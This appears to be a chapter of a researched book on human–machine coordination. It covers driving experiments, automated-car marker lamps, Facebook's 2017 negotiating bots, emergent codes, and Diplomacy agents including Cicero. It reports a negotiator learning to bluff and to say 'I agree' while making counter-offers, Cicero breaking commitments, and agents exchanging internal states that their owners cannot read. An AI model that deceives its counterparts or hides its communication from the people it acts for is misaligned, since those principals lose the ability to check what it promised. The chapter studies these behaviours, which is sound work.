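The evidence so far concerns single encounters, in which a signal only has to make an intention clear. Drivers who meet repeatedly can also take turns giving way, and explicit signals matter more for turn-taking. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people steer small robotic cars over the internet. Each pair of players drove towards each other on a single narrow road for ten rounds. The sooner a player reached the far end, the larger the bonus, up to $1.50 a round. A player could avoid a crash by leaving the road, but the car then moved 75 per cent more slowly.

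This is a repeated game of Chicken. A player who drives on while the other swerves gets b, the benefit of a clear run. A player who swerves gets b − c, where c is the loss from swerving, whether or not the other does too. If both drive on, they crash and get nothing. Two players who take turns giving way average b − c/2 each, which is better than swerving every time.

The cars had automatic braking, automatic steering, both or neither. Automatic braking stopped the car once when it came close to an obstacle and left the rest to the driver. Automatic steering steered the car sharply off the road at the last moment. Half the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which the other driver saw only when facing the sender's car. This made eight groups of 15 pairs each. The table shows the share of rounds in which players gave way as part of a pattern of turn-taking.

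| Assistance | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Messages made turn-taking several times more common among drivers who controlled their own steering. Slowing down and swerving early helped one driver give way, and messages helped the other return the favour in the next round. So signals can be useful even if drivers rarely signal today. "Thank you!" acknowledges a favour, which is hard to do with motion, though it doesn't indicate where a car is going.

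Among pairs without messaging, automatic braking increased how often one player gave way, from 34.6 to 48.6 per cent of rounds. Shirado and colleagues think the slower approach gave each player time to work out what the other would do. Automatic steering cut the share to 4.7 per cent. Players drove faster and generally left the swerving to the machine, so both cars left the road. Players who could send messages also sent fewer, and often drove past each other before one could arrive.

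The payoffs explain much of this. With automatic steering, two players who both drive straight on no longer crash. Each gets b − c\*, where c\* is the cost of the automatic swerve. If c\* is no larger than c, then in any single round driving on is at least as good as swerving whatever the other player does, and strictly better if the other swerves. Taking turns to give way would still earn more over several rounds if c\* were above c/2, but players would have to develop that pattern without the fear of a crash to prompt it.

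Players with automatic steering earned more than those in any other group, even those who managed to take turns. Among pairs with messages, they averaged $0.654 a round, compared with $0.558 for pairs with no assistance. They also had fewer collisions. Automatic steering arguably removed the problem that players had solved by cooperating, rather than damaging cooperation itself.

Two further results cast some doubt on that reading. When the cars had both systems, the automatic stop and slow swerve left players worse off than swerving by hand, so taking turns would again have been the best strategy. But players took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, with or without messages. In a separate experiment, 15 pairs had automatic steering for five rounds and then lost it. They did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five (p = 0.826), although the danger of a crash had returned.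 Fifteen pairs are too few to show that nothing changed, but pairs who gained the steering system halfway through adapted quickly. Yasseri and colleagues point out that measuring only immediate performance would have missed these effects on reciprocity.

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment with 120 pairs, compared real robotic cars with virtual ones. People communicated and reciprocated more when the cars were real, but automatic steering outweighed that benefit. The difference between real and virtual cars is also a reason to be cautious about the many pedestrian studies that use virtual reality.

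Both drivers in these experiments were people, so the results don't show how anyone treats a driverless car. But the payoffs suggest that a driver who knows the oncoming car will always get out of the way has the same reason to drive straight on as a player with automatic steering. A lamp that marks a car as automated might create this problem by removing the doubt there always is about whether a human driver will give way.

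### The turquoise lamp

The lamp that regulators are now considering indicates to pedestrians that software is driving, not that the car will stop. The industry's scale of automation helps explain whom the lamp is for. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over when asked. Level 4 cars, such as robotaxis, need no one to take over within the area or conditions they are built for, and Level 5 cars would need no one anywhere.

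*Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), from the engineering body SAE International, is the industry's non-binding recommendation for such lamps. SAE first issued it in 2019 and revised it in December 2025. Infobae's *Carros autónomos podrían ser identificados por el color de su luz* (2026) explains that the recommended colour, a blue-green usually called turquoise or cyan, differs from the red of brake lights, the amber of indicators, the white of headlamps and the flashing red or blue of emergency vehicles.

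Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to get permission for the lamps in the United States. Motor1's *Mercedes' New Automated Driving Indicator Lights Are Genius. Here's Why* reports that California allowed them on test cars for an initial two years, and Nevada allowed them on 2026 model-year production cars. According to the California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024), the permit is for studying how other road users interact with the lamps. The tests used five cars between 2023 and 2025, according to Infobae. In Germany, Mercedes has a test permit until July 2028, according to Interia's *Rewolucja w oświetleniu aut. Nowy kolor oficjalnie dopuszczony przepisami*.

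A federal rule in the United States is at an earlier stage. On 23 October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed a standard for the lamps and invited comments until late November. The lamps would be optional, but any that were fitted would have to be cyan and meet common requirements for position, brightness and visibility, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). At least one would have to be visible from the front, the rear and each side, and none could be brighter than the parking lights, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*.

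The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expected them to enter into force in January 2027. Rules for the lamps are being negotiated separately and more slowly. In June, draft specifications listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, would have made front and rear lamps mandatory. By September, the lamps were optional for manufacturers in the working draft, *ADS marker lamps* (2026) by GTB, a group of lighting experts. The draft also included a tentative statement that countries could prohibit them. The drafters still had to decide which types of vehicle to include and what the lamp should do when the indicator beside it is flashing. Mondo's *Stižu nova tirkizna svjetla na automobilima*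 reported that the UN's lighting group was due to discuss the subject again in Geneva in October.

China has gone in the opposite direction. Li Auto introduced blue-green lamps there in 2022, and Xpeng, Nio, BYD and Xiaomi followed, each with its own rules for when the lamps lit up. National lighting standards did not permit the colour on ordinary cars. The authorities have reportedly told companies to stop, and have explicitly banned the lamps on newly registered vehicles since 27 July 2026, according to auto motor und sport's *China verbietet Mercedes-Idee*.

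The Chinese case shows how easily a new signal can lose its meaning. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described finding turquoise lamps on cars from more than one manufacturer in a Chinese shopping mall. The cars had only Level 2 systems, whose drivers must watch the road. A police officer who sees someone asleep behind the wheel can rely on the lamp only if it never lights up on a car that needs an attentive driver. Dafoe and colleagues worried that poor conventions might become entrenched by accident. Here the regulator stepped in after about four years, before the public had learned what the colour meant. It could do so partly because the lamps had never been legal.

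### Whether people need the lamp

Smith's sleeping driver is also the best argument for having a lamp. A police officer can't tell from a car's motion whether its driver is allowed to sleep, read or play a game, and a pedestrian can't tell whether to heed a wave from the driver's seat. Similarly, Alexander Mankovsky, a former futurist at Mercedes, says in auto motor und sport that someone behind a slow car can't tell whether it has a cautious driver, a distracted one or software set to avoid every risk. People have no existing signal for this because cars have only recently begun to drive themselves. Driverless lorries are a simpler case. A human driver who breaks down gets out and sets up warning triangles. An empty cab can't do that, so another US agency recently allowed such lorries to use beacons mounted on the cab, as Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports.

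The evidence that marker lamps make roads safer is thin. The Legal 500 notes that the US proposal cites an international survey in which more than 80 per cent of drivers wanted a lamp to identify automated cars, but having one might not make them drive better. An April 2026 position paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs opposes making the lamps compulsory, partly because nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads. Five test cars were almost certainly too few to show one. A robotaxi company could learn more by switching the lamps on and off at random across its fleet and counting how often other drivers cut in.

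One of the main worries is that other drivers will cut in. Maxim Vovenko, who commented on the US proposal, warned that a driver who expects an automated car to avoid every collision may force it to yield or brake sharply, according to Land Line. This would be a machine penalty in traffic, and a clearer signal would make it worse. The April position paper also mentions the risk that people will single out marked cars for violence. Lamps that identify the car to police therefore also identify it to anyone who wants to take advantage of it or attack it. If the police are the main audience, a radio signal that only they can read might be better, although it would not help pedestrians.

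Learning what the lamps mean looks more manageable. Mercedes supports the US proposal on condition that the public is taught their meaning, according to SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*. A steady lamp with one meaning is much easier to learn than a Hanabi code, provided that all manufacturers use it the same way. It also avoids the problem a "WALK" panel has when there are several pedestrians, because its meaning, that software is driving, is true for all of them.

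Early braking is usually a better way than a display to show pedestrians that a car will stop. They understand it without being taught, and a display that contradicts it can put them in danger. The case for a new signal is stronger for the marker lamp, but mainly on cars that look ordinary and have someone in the driver's seat, since an empty robotaxi is already easy to recognise. The lamp would be most useful on privately owned Level 3 models, which are becoming harder to buy. Mercedes has dropped its Level 3 system in favour of a Level 2 one, according to Infobae, and BMW took its own off the options list in April 2026.

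## Two negotiating systems: one drifted from English, one was held to human play

A marker lamp has one meaning, which a regulator can fix in advance. An agent that bargains for someone needs a whole language, because it has to make offers, refuse them and settle terms. People already have languages that would do, but keeping a machine to one of them is difficult. If developers train a system only to get good results, the way it uses words, or moves in a game, can change until people can no longer work with it. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, had this problem in 2017 with a program that bargained over small objects. In 2022 the company presented Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and was designed to stay close to the way people play.

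### Haggling over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had pairs of players divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging written messages. The items were worth 10 points in total to each player, but neither could see how much each item was worth to the other. If the players failed to agree, or reported different deals at the end, both got nothing.

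In one game, two players divided a book, a hat and three balls. The first player valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2, while the second valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. If the first takes the balls and the second takes the rest, they score 6 and 10. If the first takes the book and one ball, they score only 5 and 4. Both players gain from finding out what the other wants, but each would also like the book, which makes the situation mixed-motive.

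Lewis and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate people, using 5,808 negotiations between people recruited online. The network learned to predict each next word from the conversation so far and one player's values. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, averaging 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8.

Lewis and colleagues then trained the program for reward. It negotiated with a second copy of itself, and the learning algorithm made its words more likely if the deal scored above the recent average and less likely if it scored below. The score depended only on who got which items, so using good English did not in itself raise it. When the researchers let both copies learn this way, the copies' wording diverged from human language.

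Researchers call this language drift. It probably happens because two copies that learn together only have to understand each other, which is also why "red" can come to mean "play your second card" in Hanabi. Lewis and colleagues limited the drift by letting only one copy learn, so its messages had to work on a partner that still imitated people. After every four updates for reward, they also gave it one update on the human dialogues.

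Lewis and colleagues mention the divergence from English briefly, as their reason for holding one partner fixed, which is an ordinary change to a training method. News stories in the summer of 2017 went well beyond this, claiming that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a secret language. The paper contains no evidence that the odd wording concealed a plan, or even that it was an especially efficient code. The programs that went on to negotiate with people wrote English. Most of the new sentences the researchers examined were fluent, and few participants seemed to realise they were dealing with a machine.

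### Familiar words, unfamiliar use

Lewis and colleagues also gave the program a way to look ahead. Before each message, it drafted ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. The table shows how four versions did against people, with a failed negotiation counting as zero.

| Version | Program's score | Person's score | Deals reached |
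|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training with look-ahead | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

In practice negotiations, the last version beat the imitation program by 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4 per cent of the time. But with people, it tended to repeat the same demand in different words, and many of them preferred no deal to giving in. It outscored its human partners but earned no more than the imitation program had, and the two sides together earned 8.8 points instead of 10.5.

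It also often opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this because, in the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end, and the partner rarely haggled any further. The program had learned that "I agree" makes an offer more likely to be accepted, but the phrase only has that effect because people who say it normally do agree. A machine kept to English words can still drift from the conventions that make those words useful, and this drift is harder to notice than garbled grammar.

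The program also learned to bluff. In a game where only the two hats were worth anything to it, it first asked for everything except the ball. When its partner refused, it gave up four books that were worth nothing to it, kept the hats and scored the full 10 points. Nobody had programmed it to bluff, and the bluff worked because its English looked honest.

### Codes that start from nothing

Facebook's negotiators started with English, whereas agents in research on emergent communication start with meaningless symbols and a shared reward, and develop a code as they train. By 2017 several papers had reported codes that people could interpret and seemed to have some of the structure of human language. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) investigated when such codes emerge.

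Kottur and colleagues used a guessing game between two programs, a questioner and an answerer. The answerer sees one of 64 objects, which vary in colour, shape and style (such as dotted or dashed), with four options for each. The questioner can't see the object but has to name two of its properties, for instance its colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. Both programs gain a point if the final guess gets both properties right and lose ten if it doesn't, so they have the same interests. The researchers trained the programs on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

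With 64 symbols each, the programs learned a system in which the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, such as 14 followed by 31 for a filled red triangle. This worked perfectly for objects that had an established pair, but failed for objects that didn't.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the questioner's vocabulary to three symbols and the answerer's to 12, enough for one symbol for each property and one for each value. But the questioner used its first symbol to indicate both properties at once. The answerer used its two symbols together to pick one of the 16 possible combinations, so the second symbol meant nothing without the first.

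The agents developed an orderly code only under tighter limits. Kottur and colleagues restricted the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell the first question from the second, so a question had to mean the same thing in both rounds. The questioner used one symbol to ask for the shape, another for the colour and a third for the style. The reply "1" meant "triangle" after the shape question and "blue" after the colour question.

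| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased | 74.4% |

All three pairs answered perfectly on the objects they had trained with, so the difference appeared only on new objects. The test was small. Six possible questions about each of roughly 13 new objects make 78 questions, and the percentages in the table correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers. The order of the three codes is fairly clear, but the exact figures would probably change with another set of objects.

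A person could learn the third code from a card listing three questions and 12 answers. To learn the first, they would need a list of all 64 objects, some with more than one name. The third code was also the most economical. Its two replies, each chosen from four symbols, allow 16 messages, exactly as many as there are possible answers. The other codes allowed far more messages than the programs needed, which left room for arbitrary habits. So in this game, a code could be both compact and readable to people.

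Human languages may owe their structure to similar limits. *Emerging Grounded Shared Vocabularies Between Human and Machine* (Kouwenhoven, Verhoef and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which each participant learned an invented language from the previous participant's attempts to use it. Words that were hard to learn dropped out, and the language became more regular as it passed from person to person. Two programs that never have to teach their language to anyone else are under no such pressure to make it easy to learn.

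Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore propose that people and machines develop vocabularies together by repeatedly playing communication games. They welcome some language drift, provided people take part often enough to keep up with it. Their paper is an opinion piece with no experiment of its own, and chatbots that write fluent English have since weakened the case for building a shared vocabulary from scratch. The idea may still suit narrow jobs, such as warehouse work where people and robots need a shorthand for a few recurring situations.

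### Diplomacy without human examples

Moves in a game can drift just as words can. In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of the 34 "supply centres" wins. Players need allies to make progress, although only one player can win outright. Everyone reveals their orders at the same moment, and one player's unit can support another's attack only if the supporting order matches the attack exactly. Two allies who agree on a target but not on who attacks and who supports will fail to take it.

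Researchers often study a version of Diplomacy without messages, in which players can communicate only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA for this version by self-play alone, with no records of human games. In a two-player variant, where there is nobody to ally with, DORA won 87 per cent of the points in 26 games against top human players.

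In the seven-player game, a program's score depended on which programs it played with. If all seven players are equally good, each can expect one seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built from records of human games, scored 11 per cent. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. DORA scored 7.5 per cent among six copies of a second DORA from another training run, and the second DORA scored 3.2 per cent among six copies of the first. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run probably produced its own way of cooperating, in which outsiders could not compete.

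But SearchBot is only a stand-in for people. The following year, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran a tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, and reported it in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Each of the 200 games had six people and one program. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. DORA's average score was 13 per cent over 50 games, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

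DORA had beaten the best players one against one, but its results were mediocre when it needed allies. Its average is consistent with an equal share, given the standard error of three percentage points. The self-play agents in Hanabi did far worse with strangers, probably because a Hanabi player scores nothing without the partner. In Diplomacy, tactical skill can make up for some failures to cooperate.

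### A rule for staying close to human play

The researchers also trained a version of DORA that began by imitating people and then improved through self-play. Its play moved away from human play as training went on, much as the wording of Facebook's negotiators drifted from English. In a mixed group of programs, this version scored 15 per cent, only slightly more than DORA's 13.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a more lasting restraint. Their method charges the program for every departure from human habits, for as long as it plays. Write τ(a) for how often people choose action a in a given position, Q(a) for how good the program expects that action to be, and π(a) for the probability that the program chooses it. The program maximises

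average of Q(a) − λ × average of log(π(a)/τ(a)),

where both averages use the program's own probabilities. The first term rewards good moves. The second is a standard measure of how far π has moved from τ, and λ sets the price of that distance.

At the best mixture of actions, Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be the same for every action. Otherwise the program could gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. Solving for π gives the rule

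π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people make a familiar move 90 per cent of the time and an unusual one 10 per cent of the time. The program assigns a value of 0 to the familiar move and 1 to the unusual one, and λ is 1. The familiar move gets a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, and the unusual one 0.1 × e¹ ≈ 0.27. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23. The program makes the unusual move more than twice as often as people do, but still usually makes the move they would expect.

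If λ were 10, the probabilities would be 0.89 and 0.11, almost the same as the human ones. If λ were 0.1, the program would choose the better move more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A move that people never make has τ(a) = 0, so the program never makes it either, however good it looks.

The 2022 tournament included two versions of Diplodocus, a program that used this rule both in training and during games. They averaged 27 and 26 per cent, about twice DORA's score, and ranked first and third. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

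Diplodocus's own moves were only loosely held to human play. When it predicted the other players' moves, it assumed values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001. At that setting, an advantage of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scoring scale multiplies the odds of a move by about 22,000. The human records therefore mattered mostly for predicting what others would do. It seems that a good partner can play moves people seldom choose, as long as it can predict how they are likely to respond.

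### What Cicero's English achieved

Cicero plays full Diplomacy, with private messages in ordinary English, and plans its moves with the same kind of rule. It works out what the other players probably intend, partly from their messages, and chooses its own moves. A language model then writes messages to fit the plan. This ties the messages to a definite plan, which Facebook's 2017 negotiators lacked. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the human average. It finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

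Those scores can't show whether Cicero won through its diplomacy or its tactics. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first had seven copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games, with three of the seven allowed to send messages. In some games the three wrote freely, in others only messages about moves got through, and in the rest each message was replaced by a random one from an old game. The best of these arrangements added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference indistinguishable from zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

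They then ran 24 games with people, who were told that some players were bots and had to guess which. Cicero won 20 games, compared with about 14 expected by chance, since copies of it filled 99 of the 168 places. It also finished with more supply centres than people did in each of the seven countries, by a wide margin in some (7.9 to 1.0 as Austria) and a narrow one in others (4.1 to 3.9 as Italy).

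To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players for their planned moves before each round of talks. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move they had not planned. A program also compared what players said they would do with the orders they gave and flagged broken commitments.

| Sender | Recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
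|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as other people did, although it seems to have broken commitments less often. The evidence on broken commitments is weak, because only about half of the messages flagged as broken commitments were. The program that flagged them also missed many betrayals, such as a false promise of a general alliance that mentioned no particular move. Cicero can also break a commitment without planning to, by changing its plan after sending a message and not telling anyone.

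People nevertheless marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable. Of the 45 lies that people admitted to telling one another in their messages, the recipients spotted five.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7 per cent of all the messages people sent were deliberate lies to Cicero and 0.6 per cent were deliberate lies to other people. But people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. Lies made up about 5.3 per cent of the messages to Cicero and 2.0 per cent of those to other people, a less than threefold difference instead of a sixfold one. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied more because they believed that Cicero does not hold grudges.

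By the end of a game, players could identify the bots fairly reliably. Cicero may therefore have been less persuasive because of its messages, which Wongkamjan and colleagues found more transactional than those of good human players, or because people discounted whatever a bot wrote. A fairer test would have human players send some of Cicero's messages as their own, and have Cicero send some messages written by humans. If people still ignored the human-written messages sent from Cicero's account, better English would not help.

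### What agents use with one another

Cicero had to write English because it was playing with people. Two agents that deal only with each other could use something else, but agents built on language models already share English and usually exchange ordinary text. Developers often put this text into a structured format, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, with labelled fields for the task, its progress and the result. Such a format is new, but unlike a private code, it has public rules and messages that a programmer can read.

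GibberLink, a demonstration from early 2025, looks much more like a secret language. Two voice assistants discover during a phone call that they are both software and switch from speech to rapid chirps. The chirps encode ordinary text, which anyone with the right software can recover. A person listening can't follow the conversation by ear, but the agents' owners can read every word if they keep a record.

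Exchanging internal states is a more serious departure. A language model computes long lists of numbers before it picks each word, and researchers have connected models so that one passes some of these numbers directly to another. This saves the work of writing and reading words and preserves information that is lost when the model picks a single word, but it leaves no message to read. As with Kottur and colleagues' first two codes, an observer would learn very little about what the numbers mean from good results on familiar tasks.

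How much that matters depends on whose agents are talking. If one firm runs both agents and they are only dividing up a search of its files, the firm can judge them by the result. An AI delegate that negotiates with another company's delegate is in a mixed-motive situation, and its owner may need to know whether it revealed the highest price she would pay or agreed to something she never authorised. Wongkamjan and colleagues could look for broken commitments only because Cicero wrote in English and its orders were on record, and even then half of the cases flagged were false alarms. If the agents exchanged internal states instead, an investigator would first have to work out what they had promised.

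The agents could summarize their exchange in English afterwards, but the summary might not match what they had exchanged. It would be safer for the receiving agent to act on the same readable message that its owner can check. This would be somewhat slower, which is acceptable when a contract is at stake but probably not when two copies of the same program are sorting files.

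## Promises and threats exchanged with a machine

A player can understand a message and still be unable to rely on it, because the sender may not act on it. In a mixed-motive situation, a player who plans to defect has as much reason to promise cooperation as one who plans to cooperate, and a threat to retaliate is just as easy to make and not carry out. Talk still raises cooperation between people, and two experiments tested whether it also does so with a machine. In the 2018 experiment, the machine was a program with a fixed list of messages, and its partners did not know whether they were playing with a program or a person. In the 2026 experiment, the machine was a chatbot, and its partners knew they were playing with one.

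### A program that announces its strategy

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) first tested programs that could not talk. They compared 25 algorithms for repeated two-player games, and only S++ did well on all six of their measures at every length of game. S++ soon learned to cooperate with copies of itself but did poorly with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds each, S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People also failed to cooperate consistently with one another in these games.

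Crandall and colleagues then extended S++ to send and respond to messages, and called the result S# (pronounced "S sharp"). To see how it works, suppose it plays a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

Before the first round, S# works out a set of strategies from the rules of the game, which Crandall and colleagues call experts. Many are built around a deal S# could offer. In one deal, both players always cooperate, for 3 points each. In a more selfish one, the partner always cooperates while S# defects every other round, which gives S# an average of 4 points and the partner 1.5. The partner would still do better under this deal than under mutual defection. For each deal, S# has one strategy that punishes a partner who breaks it and one that doesn't. Other strategies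 involve no deal, such as learning the partner's habits and playing the best reply.

S# then discards the experts that seem unable to earn enough. It keeps an aspiration level α, the number of points per round that it treats as achievable, and considers an expert only if the most that expert could earn is at least α. After following one expert for m rounds and earning an average of R, it updates the level:

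new α = λᵐ × old α + (1 − λᵐ) × R

The number λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the aspiration α change more slowly. Suppose α starts at 4 and λᵐ is 0.8. Only the selfish deal can reach 4, so S# tries it. If the partner refuses and both players keep defecting, R is 1 and α falls to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. After another spell of mutual defection, α falls to 2.92, which makes the fair deal, worth 3, good enough.

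S# then uses the partner's messages to narrow its choice of experts. If the partner has just proposed that both cooperate, S# keeps only the experts that fit the proposal, which excludes the selfish deal. If no acceptable expert fits, S# disregards the proposal. It then picks one of the remaining experts, follows it for the next m rounds and repeats the process.

The chosen expert also determines what S# writes. When the expert enforces the fair deal by punishing defection, S# opens by proposing the deal and threatening to punish any breach. It praises a partner who complies and complains about one who doesn't. If the partner gains by defecting, S# announces a punishment, sends gloating messages during it and then sends a message of forgiveness. The punishment continues until the partner has earned less than the deal would have given. In this game that takes two rounds. The partner gets 5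 points for defecting and at most 1 in each round of punishment, for a total of at most 7 over the three rounds instead of 9 under the deal.

These messages describe a strategy that S# is already following, so it usually does what it proposes. The more often a partner breaks its own proposals, the less S# takes them into account. If a partner repeatedly ignores the program's proposals, S# stops sending messages.

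### Talk with a hidden partner

In the last of three studies with people, 66 volunteers played three games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, through a computer interface that hid who or what the partner was. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor pairs of a person and the algorithm S# cooperated often. When players could choose messages from a fixed list, mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair.

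S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. Yet participants rated S# and human partners similarly for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and they thought S# was human about as often as they thought a real person was. With so few participants, the study could have missed modest differences.

People understood the messages and acted on them. The study shows that a program can get people to cooperate by using ready-made sentences, as long as its behaviour matches them. Because the study hid the partner's identity, it can't show whether people would have believed the same promises and threats from a partner they knew was a program.

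Pairs of S# programs that could talk cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to two differences. S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it had begun, whereas many people did, and those people almost always earned less as a result. A sizeable share of people also broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had matched S# in both respects, human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S#. The estimate assumes that nothing else in the games would have changed, but a player who had come to trust a partner might have behaved differently, for better or worse.

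### Talk with a known chatbot

Anwar and Georgalos told their participants what they were playing against. Each of the 234 people played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with the payoffs and the 80 per cent chance of another round described earlier. Most played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, which started each game with no memory of the previous ones. Each point was worth 8 pence, and one game, chosen at random, determined a participant's pay. Participants who were able to chat could write whatever they liked.

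| Partner | Chat | Laboratory | Cooperation, all games | Cooperation, last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | Birmingham | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | Lancaster | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | Lancaster | 85% | 83% |
| Person | Before every round | Birmingham | 76% | 80% |

The figures count only the participants' own choices, not GPT-5.2's. One conversation before a game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. The gap between people with and without chat narrowed a little as those without it gained experience, but was still close to 30 points in the last three games.

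When they could talk, people also cooperated at least as much with the chatbot as with each other, so there was no sign of a machine penalty. Cooperation was about 8 points higher with the chatbot, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games (p = 0.562).

Anwar and Georgalos ran out of participants in Lancaster and moved to Birmingham for two of the four groups, so every comparison between chat and no chat, and between a human and an AI partner, is also a comparison between the two universities. That difference probably can't explain a gap of 35 points, but it could explain one of 8. People also had 120 seconds to talk to GPT-5.2 before each round, to allow for its delays, but only 40 seconds to talk to another person. The experiment had no group of human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether talk helps more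 with a machine or with a person.

### What people did with the chatbot's cooperation

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people followed by finding the mix of strategies that best explained their choices, allowing for some mistakes. Tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous choice. Grim means cooperating until the partner defects, then defecting in every later round.

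| Estimated strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two others | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that when people can talk before every round, they reciprocate with a human partner and cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The table supports a weaker claim. Three conditional strategies account for more than half of the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 every round: Grim, punishing a defection for two rounds, and repeating a choice after a good result but changing it after a bad one. The rate of unconditional cooperation was also not quite significantly different between human and AI partners (p = 0.062), although the rate of tit-for-tat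 was (p = 0.001).

Several of these strategies look identical as long as nobody defects. Someone who would never forgive a betrayal and someone who would forgive anything both cooperate with a partner who cooperates. Researchers can tell them apart only in rounds after a defection, which made up just 16 per cent of the total when people chatted with GPT-5.2 every round. Many participants who seem to trust the chatbot unconditionally may never have had a reason to punish it.

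### Whose promises, and whose threats

According to Anwar and Georgalos, participants kept their promises but carried out their threats only about half the time. These figures combine people and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 made nearly all of these promises and threats, so the figures are weak evidence about how people treat machines.

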